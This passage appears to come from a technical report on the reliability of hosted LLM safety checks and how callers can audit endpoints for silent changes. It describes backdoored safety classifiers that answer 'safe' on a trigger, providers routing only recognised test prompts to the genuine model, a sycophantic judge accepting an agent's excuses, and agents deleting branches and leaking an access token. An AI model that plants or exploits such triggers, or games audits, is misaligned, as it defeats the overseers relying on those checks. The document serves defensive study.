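Differences also occur at well-known companies. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints at nine providers, all serving Meta's Llama models (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). Because Meta publishes the weights, they could run the models themselves and compare. Eleven endpoints differed, even though the researchers accepted any endpoint consistent with the weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so that ordinary 16-bit serving would not count against it.

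All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Azure's passed. Some differences were large. By the researchers' measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine providers disclosed an optimisation that would alter outputs. One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantization but passed every test, so either it had not quantized those endpoints or the test missed the quantization. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper states that nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

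That audit is now more than two years old. In 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
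| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0.0 |

The monitoring found no changes in OpenAI's endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models, so this is weak evidence that open models change more often. The changes do show that a hosted copy of a model can change even when its weights are public.

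The researchers counted only large shifts, to avoid false alarms. Among other conditions, the average log probability had to move by more than 1.0. In the example where the score fell from 0.52 to 0.47, each log probability moves by only about 0.1. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different prompt, but it suggests that their count leaves out many changes that could flip borderline verdicts. However, at least one of the 37 shifts they counted seems to have affected only how the endpoint displayed its tokens.

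When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A smaller test from August 2026 supports the same conclusion. Wu, Ying and colleagues at a Tencent laboratory compared six third-party endpoints for a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own API. All six differed from the official API on 12 short prompts, while a second sample from the official API did not. The endpoint labelled as running at 8-bit precision deviated least, so a provider that discloses quantization may be closer to the original than one that discloses nothing. The test could not identify the cause of any difference, and endpoints that deviated more did not score clearly worse on a science exam.

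### Hidden prompts and silent updates

A provider can also change a verdict by placing its own instructions before the caller's. The model receives both as one text. If the hidden instructions tell it to be helpful and avoid needless warnings, they conflict with a policy prompt that asks for caution. One sentence can be enough to change a model's answers. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in a system prompt that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models mostly stopped identifying themselves correctly.

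Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues list three occasions in 2025 when users of X received a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. These incidents affected the chatbot on X and are not evidence that the prompts behind xAI's API also changed.

An update to the weights can have similar effects without anyone intending them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard evaluations and a user trial had looked good, that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. A sycophantic judge that sees the agent's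 reasoning, as the SafeHarness judge does, might be too willing to accept the agent's explanation of why a dangerous command is necessary.

Dedicated moderation services change as well. OpenAI says in its guide to its moderation endpoint that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. In September 2024 it introduced a new moderation model based on GPT-4o. Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is, is due to close after 2026, according to the notice on its website. Its users will have to choose new thresholds for whatever replaces it, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier does not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

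### Serving faults

A model with the correct weights can still give wrong answers if the software that runs it is faulty. Anthropic had three overlapping faults of this kind in August and September 2025, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second, a misconfiguration, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Two steps of the calculation used different precision and gave different results for which token was most likely, so the most likely token was sometimes excluded.

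That third fault would be particularly harmful to a one-word verdict. If "unsafe" is the most likely token and the software discards it, the model has to output another token, which may well be "safe". Anthropic said that its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, but a one-word answer leaves no room to recover.

Anthropic also stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. If that is true, these mistakes were unintentional, but they could still have impaired a caller's safety check.

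### Filters and fallback models

Many providers screen requests for harmful content before, during or after generation. Most customers rarely notice this, but a safety check sends harmful content to the model by design, so the provider's filter is most likely to intervene on the messages the caller most needs to judge.

Providers report blocked content in different ways. Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI describes an error when the filter blocks a prompt and a finish reason of "content_filter" when it blocks an answer. Approved customers can ask to have the filter relaxed. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models describes a stop reason of "refusal" when its classifiers interrupt a reply. A model may also decline in ordinary prose because it treats the message it should classify as a request to fulfil.

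A parser can mistake a prose refusal for a verdict. If the SafeHarness judge replied "I can't help with this, but please stay safe", the parser would find SAFE in the first line and approve the call. The caller can prevent this by accepting a reply only if its first line is exactly one permitted word.

Errors that return no verdict are easier to recognise, but their effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose the provider's filter blocks 300 of the 1,000 harmful messages that the hypothetical messaging service receives each day, and none of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 0.03% of requests fail, but if the software allows messages that have no verdict, all 300 get through, along with 5% of the other 700. The service then misses 335 harmful messages a day, instead of the 50 it would miss without the filter. If the software blocked messages that have no verdict, the service would miss only 35,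 but a real filter would also stop some harmless messages because it follows the provider's policy, not the caller's.

A provider can send a sensitive request to another model instead of refusing it. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. The announcement concerned the chat application, but the same design behind an API would change a safety check's verdicts only on sensitive requests. Wu, Ying and colleagues describe a dishonest version, in which the provider's classifier recognises test questions and sends only those to the genuine model, while everything else goes to a substitute. When the routing is for safety, the classifier would instead separate harmful text from harmless text, so the caller would get the intended model for nearly all of its traffic and a different one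 for the text that the check is meant to catch. Testing the endpoint with harmless prompts would not reveal the switch.

### What pinning a version fixes

Providers often offer both a general model name, which they can point to a newer version at any time, and a dated one such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Requesting the dated name, called pinning, is worth doing because it lets the caller decide when to move to new weights and measure the error rates again first. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected no change in that GPT-4o version between June and December 2025.

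| Change | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Planned update to the weights | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
| Cheaper model under the same name | No |
| Quantization | Only if the provider treats precision as part of the version |
| Hidden system prompt | No |
| Serving fault | No |
| New filter or fallback rule | No, unless the provider ties its rules to the version |

Anthropic's faults show the limit of pinning a model version. Its documentation promises that models with the same date in their names are identical and do not change. The weights of Claude Sonnet 4 may well have stayed the same throughout August 2025, but the faults could still have changed the verdicts of safety checks that used a pinned version.

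Some APIs report more than the model version. For example, OpenAI's has included a `system_fingerprint` field that is meant to change when the serving configuration does. A caller can log this field and rerun labelled messages whenever it changes. But the provider supplies the fingerprint, as it does the model's name, so a caller that wants independent evidence has to test the endpoint's behaviour.

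## Scattered and targeted wrong verdicts

A quantized model gives wrong verdicts on messages near the threshold, and a faulty server gives them on whichever messages reach it. An attacker who can choose which verdicts to change needs to change only a few. Those few barely move the averages that a caller watches, but they may do more harm than the scattered errors.

The hypothetical messaging service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Suppose one attacker sends 20 of the harmful messages, and the check would normally catch 19 of them. On one day, the provider serves a degraded model that catches 85% of harmful messages. On another day, the model works normally, but the attacker changes the verdicts on their own 20 messages to SAFE.

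| | Ordinary day | Degraded model | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 150 | 69 |
| Catch rate | 95.0% | 85.0% | 93.1% |
| Attacker's messages that get through | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 on average | 20 of 20 |
| Total flags, including 9,990 false alarms | 10,940 | 10,840 | 10,921 |

Judged by the catch rate, the degraded model is the bigger problem, but it still stops 17 of the attacker's 20 messages.

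The service could not detect either problem from a single day's flag count, because chance alone moves the daily total by about 100 in either direction. Over a month, the degraded model would produce 3,000 fewer flags, which the service could notice because chance variation over that period is about 550. A one-day attack would still lower the monthly total by only 19, too few to notice. Known-answer tests (inputs whose correct verdict the caller already knows) would expose the degraded model sooner, but would miss the attack unless they happened to include the attacker's messages.

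Scattered errors can still help an attacker who retries. If each rewording of a message has an independent 5% chance of getting through, five rewordings give a 23% chance that at least one does. With the degraded model, that chance is 56%.

### Backdoors

A router or an intruder can cause targeted errors by editing chosen replies. A backdoor can cause them without anyone editing a reply. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. In a safety check, anyone who knows the trigger could add it to a message the model would otherwise call UNSAFE and make the model answer SAFE.

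TLS, signed replies and pinned versions don't help against a backdoored model, because the model itself produces the false verdict. The verdict has full integrity if the caller chose a model that already had the backdoor, since the intended model produced it, but not if someone replaced the intended model with a backdoored copy.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that audits which look only at a model's outputs fail when the auditor doesn't know the trigger, while queries that contain the trigger expose the backdoor directly. Specialised detectors may not transfer to safety checks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs to look for triggers that change whether the model refuses. BEAT failed on six models whose backdoors changed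 a classification instead, as a backdoor in a safety check would.

### What cryptography says about finding them

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a customer can detect a backdoor in a classifier that someone else trained. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of its loan-approval classifier to a dishonest trainer, who keeps a secret key. Anyone who has the key can alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

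Their first theorem applies to every training procedure, but only when the examiner can do no more than send inputs and read outputs. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The bank can therefore test accuracy on as much data as it likes without learning anything about the backdoor. Seeing other people's altered applications does not help anyone make new ones either. The theorem assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

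In the second theorem, the examiner has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but still no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one. The result covers only two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer built from random weights. For one kind, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that a different mathematical problem is hard. These backdoors are also easier to copy, because an observer who sees one altered input can alter others.

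Neither theorem shows that any deployed language model has a backdoor. The classifiers in the theorems take lists of numbers, which a trigger can change imperceptibly, whereas a message consists of words. The first theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoor would stay hidden from someone who can read the weights. The second concerns networks far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept because developers normally go on to train all the layers of a network.

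Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who has the weights, provided that the developer scrambles the network with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation before releasing it. They extended the idea to language models under a further assumption and called their constructions "purely theoretical".

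*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. Training teaches such a model a rule for recognising triggers, and a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by the same method. Kaneko tested this on three known attacks and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoored models followed the rule with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 80% to 88% accuracy.

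| Result | Models covered | What the examiner has | Can the examiner succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Two kinds of small random network | Weights and training data | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated before release | Weights | No |
| Kaneko | Models backdoored only through training labels | Weights and labelled trigger examples | Yes, can recover the trigger rule |

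The first row describes a caller who uses a model through an endpoint. Kaneko's result gives this caller little reassurance, because the caller has no weights and usually no examples of the trigger. Kaneko names the lack of trigger examples as the remaining obstacle even for defenders who have the weights.

A defender might also neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the trigger changes the input less than the averaging covers, and an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. A follow-up, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), shows that a defender can provably remove or weaken some backdoors without seeing the weights. These methods need the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and it is hard to see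 what structure that would be when the classifier judges whether a message is harmful.

### ToxScreen: searching for the trigger

The theorems concern the best possible backdoor, and cruder ones may be easier to find. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, found that most had tested their defences only on outdated attacks, which creates a false sense of security.

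In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a test set of roughly 800 backdoored models. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trusted copy for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger. One group of models consists of safety classifiers that label harmful prompts as safe when the trigger is present. The researchers made these classifiers by training six general models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". They did not use commercial moderation products.

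The detector that worked best is a simple search:

1. Collect about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the real trigger to the list.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 harmful prompts, at the position where the trigger works.
3. Count how often the model then answers "safe".
4. Rank the candidates by that count and look for one that stands out.

Across all the behaviours tested, the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The search worked well on the Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B safety classifiers. Hughes and colleagues report that the trigger made these models label 83% to 100% of harmful prompts "safe", although their summary table gives 70% for Gemma. No candidate stood out in this way on clean versions of the models. Three more sophisticated methods, which constructed triggers using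 the model's internal gradients, never found the real one. They produced generic strings that made the model misbehave whether or not it had a backdoor.

The search fails when ordinary strings have the same effect as the trigger. On the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, possibly because the model had learned to react to any odd text in that position. The real trigger ranked first, but more than 23,000 other strings also worked, so a defender who didn't already know the trigger would have had no reason to pick it out. On the OLMo-3-7B classifier, the trigger ranked 23rd because other strings worked better.

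A defender can still act on such a result. A safety classifier that accepts harmful messages whenever someone adds a random word is unfit for use, whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues likewise consider a model suspicious if almost anything can mislead it. They also found that a measurement of the model's internal sensitivity separates most real triggers from generic strings. This measurement requires access to the model's weights. Its value for safety classifiers is also less clear, because they define it for refusals and sentiment.

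The test favoured the defender, because the list always contained the real trigger and the researchers knew where to insert it. In practice, a trigger might be a longer phrase, a writing style or a topic. The search needs only labels, so a caller could in principle run it through an endpoint, but testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts would take 3.6 million requests. The provider could also recognise the search and return different answers.

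### When one provider serves both models

One company may serve both a safety check and the model it watches, such as an agent. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch in March 2026. Auto mode has been the default on several plans since August 2026.

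This arrangement adds no second company to trust, and it gives a check to many users who previously had none. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

The disadvantage is that one fault can affect both models at once. An outage is easiest to handle because the caller can see it. Anthropic's documentation lists an error message for when auto mode blocks an action it cannot evaluate. A silent fault is worse. Suppose an agent normally proposes a harmful action in 0.1% of its calls and the check misses 5% of those, so 5 harmful actions go through in every 100,000 calls. Suppose also that, 1% of the time, a serving fault causes the agent to propose harmful actions in 2% of its calls and the check to miss 50% of them.

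The true rate is about 15 harmful actions per 100,000 calls. Multiplying the two average rates gives only about 6.5, which is too low because the agent and the check perform worst at the same time. An intruder in the provider's systems could go further and make the agent propose an action of the intruder's choice and the check approve it.

Similar models make similar mistakes even without a fault. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. At that level, ten judges provide only about as much information as $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21) \approx 3.5$ independent ones. The correlation was substantial among both open-weight judges and frontier ones (the most capable models), so errors may still be somewhat correlated when the judges come from different providers.

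### What happens after a false verdict

**Harmful actions go ahead.** An internal log at Anthropic records agents deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempting changes to a production database. A check on an agent is supposed to stop such actions. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents, not to false verdicts, but checks have also given ordinary false verdicts on real actions. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode, auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

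**Harmless people and actions get blocked.** In the same evaluation, the check wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 real tool calls (0.4%). These were also ordinary errors, and they interrupted an agent's work rather than silencing a person. An attacker could aim such errors at someone. If the messaging service's check flagged all 20 harmless messages one user sent in a day, that user could lose their account, but the service's daily false alarms would rise only from 9,990 to about 10,010.

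**Audit records become false** because a log of verdicts records a falsified SAFE as an ordinary SAFE. After the targeted attack, the messaging service would have about 989,000 messages marked safe that day, 20 of them the attacker's. An auditor who reread 1,000 of those messages, chosen at random, would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20, and an auditor who reviewed only flagged messages would have no chance.

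Developers often use an LLM judge to compare the safety of two models, but the comparison can mislead if the judge misses a larger share of one model's harmful answers. Suppose each model gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000. If the judge misses 15% of them for both, both models look somewhat safer than they are, but the comparison is still fair. If it misses 5% for one and 25% for the other, it counts 95 harmful answers against 75, and the second model looks safer. The judge misses 30 harmful answers in total in both cases.

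Researchers have measured uneven errors of this kind in judgements of correctness rather than harm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

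**Wrong verdicts can affect later classifiers.** Companies can use stored verdicts as labels to train the next classifier. If the errors are random, more data can compensate. Kaneko cites a standard result that if each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, below one half, a learner needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples. For $\eta = 0.15$, that is roughly twice as many. More data does not fix errors that follow a pattern, because the new classifier learns the pattern. If every message that mentions a certain website is labeled "safe", the new classifier will probably treat the website as a sign of safety and keep doing so after the company repairs the original check. As evidence that corrupted labels can do this, Kaneko discusses 2024 experiments by Rando and Tramèr in which false preference labels, which tell a model which of two answers is better, created a lasting backdoor.

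## Testing an endpoint from the outside

A caller can gather their own evidence about an endpoint, without the provider's cooperation, by sending it chosen inputs and studying the replies. Some published tests cost less than a cent to run. How much a test reveals depends on what the caller can compare the replies with and whether the provider can tell the test from an ordinary request.

### Known-answer tests

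The simplest approach is to mix known-answer tests in with the ordinary requests. For a safety check, these are messages that people have already labelled, sent with the usual policy prompt. Suppose somebody flips a share $q$ of all verdicts at random, from SAFE to UNSAFE or the reverse. Each test escapes with probability $1-q$, so the chance that at least one of $n$ tests catches a flip is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

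If $q$ is 2%, 150 tests give a 95% chance. If $q$ is 0.2%, the same chance takes about 1,500 tests.

The formula assumes that the intended model never gets a test wrong. If it errs on one test in 1,000, an honest endpoint will still fail at least one of 150 tests about 14% of the time. The problem is much worse if the tests are ordinary harmful messages, because the messaging service's check already misses 5% of them. Random flips at a rate of 2% would raise that to 6.8%, and the service would need about 1,800 tests to detect the increase with 95% probability at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Messages that the intended model practically never misjudges make better tests.

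Such clear cases help detect tampering but not quantization, which mostly affects verdicts near the threshold. To detect a changed model, the caller also needs borderline messages. A single verdict on a borderline message can't show whether the model changed, so the caller has to send each message many times and compare how often each verdict comes back.

### When the tests miss the flips

In the formula, $q$ is the share of tests whose verdicts are flipped, which equals the share in ordinary traffic only if the flips are random. If the flips depend on a trigger that no test contains, $q$ is zero and no number of tests will detect them. Even a million such tests would miss the attacker who changed the verdicts on 20 of their own messages. Rechecking real traffic could catch this attacker in principle, but the service would have to recheck about 150,000 of the day's million messages for a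 95% chance of including one of the 20.

In their Ventor-QTest paper, Wu and colleagues describe a dishonest provider that sends only the tests it recognises to the genuine model. This provider would also pass. If the tests come from a public list, the provider can look them up. A private list works for longer, but the provider sees each test as it arrives and can remember any that the caller reuses. If the provider recognises only 90% of the tests and answers those honestly, a flip rate of 2% still falls to 0.2% among the tests, and the caller needs 1,500 tests instead of 150.

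Tests of a safety check are easier to hide than most statistical audits, which need more unusual prompts. All requests to the check have the same policy prompt and differ only in the case, so a labelled message in that format looks like any other. The caller can keep the tests hard to spot by drawing new ones from recently reviewed traffic and using each only a few times.

### Model equality testing

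Known-answer tests reduce each reply to right or wrong. A caller with a trusted copy of the model, the reference model, can instead compare everything the two produce. Gao and colleagues used such a method, model equality testing, for their audit of Llama endpoints. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several completions of each from the reference model and from the endpoint, with the same settings. In the main experiments, the 25 prompts were 100-character fragments of Wikipedia in five languages, and completions had at most 50 tokens.
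2. Measure how alike two completions of the same prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same token. A function that scores the similarity of two texts in this way is called a string kernel.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), $\bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$. The three terms are the average similarity between two completions from the reference model, between two from the endpoint, and between one from each. If the endpoint runs the reference model, the averages agree and the result is zero apart from chance.
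4. Find out how large chance alone can make the result by drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times. Flag the endpoint if its MMD exceeds 95% of these values.

A test's power is the probability that it flags an endpoint that differs. With an average of ten completions per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). The test also had a more than 50% chance of detecting a Llama model after one round of further training. It always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

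The method also works on one-word verdicts. If the reference model answers "unsafe" to a message with probability $a$ and the endpoint does so with probability $b$, the MMD for that message reduces to $2(a-b)^2$. This is 0.058 for the earlier substitute that answered UNSAFE 80 times in 100 instead of 97, and 0.005 for the message whose score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The caller can therefore audit with the safety check's own prompts, but a one-word reply carries much less evidence than 50 tokens do, so subtle changes take many more calls to detect.

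### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing sends the same prompt repeatedly, which a provider could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a test that sends each prompt to the provider once and repeats it only on the auditor's own machine. Their paper, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

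1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations and get one reply to each from the endpoint.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the reference model.
3. Score every reply with the reference model. At each position, the model orders its whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the actual tokens' ranks. A high score means that the reply contains words the reference model would seldom choose.
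4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local ones, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. Check whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly.

In symbols, if the endpoint's reply to prompt $i$ scores $s_i$ and the $m$ local replies score $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$, the fraction is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the reference model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere. A different model's replies tend to bunch up, often at the high end. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching by sorting the $n$ fractions and comparing them with evenly spaced points:

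$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n},$$

where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest fraction.

Zhu and colleagues tested providers that send only some requests to a substitute. They averaged a test's statistical power over every share of substituted requests from 0 to 100%. A test that couldn't detect substitution, and raised alarms only at the permitted 5% false-alarm rate, would score 0.05.

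| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests used 100 calls to the endpoint. The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit models, but neither test detected 8-bit models well. Hidden system prompts that told the model to drop its safety rules were far easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 on them.

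The rank-based test is also less sensitive to harmless formatting differences. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's copy of Mistral in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each reply, a difference that a safety check's parser would ignore. When the researchers put the space back, model equality testing flagged the copy in 21.1% of trials, close to the rank-based test's 18.8%.

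The rank-based test requires the model's weights and 10,000 replies generated locally. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows the method. Its prompts resemble ordinary traffic on a general chat endpoint but would stand out on an account that otherwise sends only moderation requests. The caller could run the audit from a second account, but would then have to assume the provider treats both accounts alike.

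### Fingerprints from single tokens

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) showed that very short replies can identify a model if there are enough of them. The method relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Qwen3-Max always answered 42.

Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, letters, colours and animals, in four languages. This gave 40 probes, one for each combination of question and language. He put each probe to most models 30 times at temperature 1, and the frequencies of a model's answers form its fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, he calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each probe and took the average. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

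To measure the error rates, he split each model's answers in half. Comparing two halves from the same model simulates an honest endpoint, and comparing halves from different models simulates a substitution. He reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects honest endpoints as often as it accepts substitutes.

| Probes used | Single-token queries | Equal error rate |
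|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The whole study cost $34.44 for about 326,000 replies, so price is no obstacle to frequent testing. The substitutes were all different models, so the error rates don't show how well the method detects a quantized copy of the same model. The error rates also apply to comparisons between halves of the data collected from the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared copies of a model at different providers, the fingerprints were further apart, and the probability that a pair from the same model was closer together than a pair from different models fell from 97.1% to 88.0%.

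A one-word fingerprint closely resembles a safety check's output, but Bruckner's study left out moderation models and models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off. A caller could apply the same idea to a safety check by replacing the questions about numbers and colours with borderline messages. Nobody has published error rates for that version.

### Ventor-QTest

Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek endpoints using Ventor-QTest, which also uses single-token replies but fixes in advance how large a difference it should be able to detect. The test needs log probabilities from the reference model but only text from the endpoint.

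The auditor writes 12 prompts that each ask the model to pick one of two to four digits, with equal or weighted odds. One call per prompt to the reference model gives the probability of each digit. The auditor then sends each prompt to the endpoint 50 times, 600 calls in all, and counts the answers. Anything other than a permitted digit goes into a category of its own, so no reply drops out. The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

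$$D(b \,\|\, a) = \sum_i b_i \ln\frac{b_i}{a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the reference model's probability for answer $i$ and $b_i$ is the endpoint's. Counts from a small sample produce a divergence above zero even when the models are identical. Wu and colleagues estimate this excess by simulation and subtract it, then average over the 12 prompts. Another 20,000 simulated audits show how large the average can get by chance.

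The number of calls depends on the smallest average divergence the auditor wants to detect. Wu and colleagues' plan gives a 90% chance of detecting that divergence and at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of six endpoints.

| Smallest average divergence | Calls per endpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 360 |
| 0.03 | 624 |
| 0.02 | 948 |
| 0.01 | 1,908 |

If a safety check's UNSAFE answers fall from 97 to 80 in 100, the divergence is about 0.23. A few hundred calls are plenty to detect this if every test message shifts that much. A fall from 52 to 47 is a divergence of only 0.005, which would take almost 4,000 calls to detect if the trend in the table continues. At the prices Wu and colleagues recorded for short prompts, those calls would cost only a few cents, though a long policy prompt would cost more.

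The actual rate of false alarms is unknown because the researchers tried only one honest endpoint, the official API, and its one pass is compatible with almost any rate. Their calculation also treats repeated calls as independent. If a provider sends all calls in a session to the same server, the replies may be correlated, which would make the calculated confidence too high.

An endpoint that usually serves the right model but sometimes serves a much worse one can look normal on average. Ventor-QTest therefore has a second part, in which the endpoint generates 20 long texts and the reference model is used to score how surprising each of 500 tokens per text is. One of the seven endpoints had the smallest typical deviation but the second-largest extreme deviation. This part takes 10,000 calls to the reference model per endpoint. It describes the spread of the deviations but gives no pass-or-fail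 result.

### The case against software-only audits

Cai and colleagues object that no test of this kind is reliable against a provider that makes subtle changes or adapts to being tested. They tried several kinds of test against substitution strategies a provider might realistically use.

To test partial substitution, researchers mixed replies from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from their 8-bit versions and ran model equality testing on the mixtures. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged about 5% of the samples, which is the rate expected from false alarms alone. For smaller models, it flagged fewer than 20% of the samples even when every reply came from the 8-bit version.

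That second finding conflicts with Gao and colleagues, who report good power against everything they tried, including 8-bit versions of small models, except 16-bit weights. Zhu and colleagues' figures for Gemma and Mistral support Cai and colleagues, but they come from fewer and shorter replies than Gao and colleagues used. A caller can't count on detecting 8-bit serving from text alone.

Benchmark scores may not reveal that a provider has substituted an 8-bit version of a model. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. The 8-bit version of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.03 points higher than the original. A provider could also store the right answers to well-known benchmarks or send those questions to the genuine model.

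A substitute model with the same score is good enough for a safety check only if the caller measured the score on the kind of messages the check handles and the provider didn't recognise the test. Even then, two models with the same catch rate can miss different messages.

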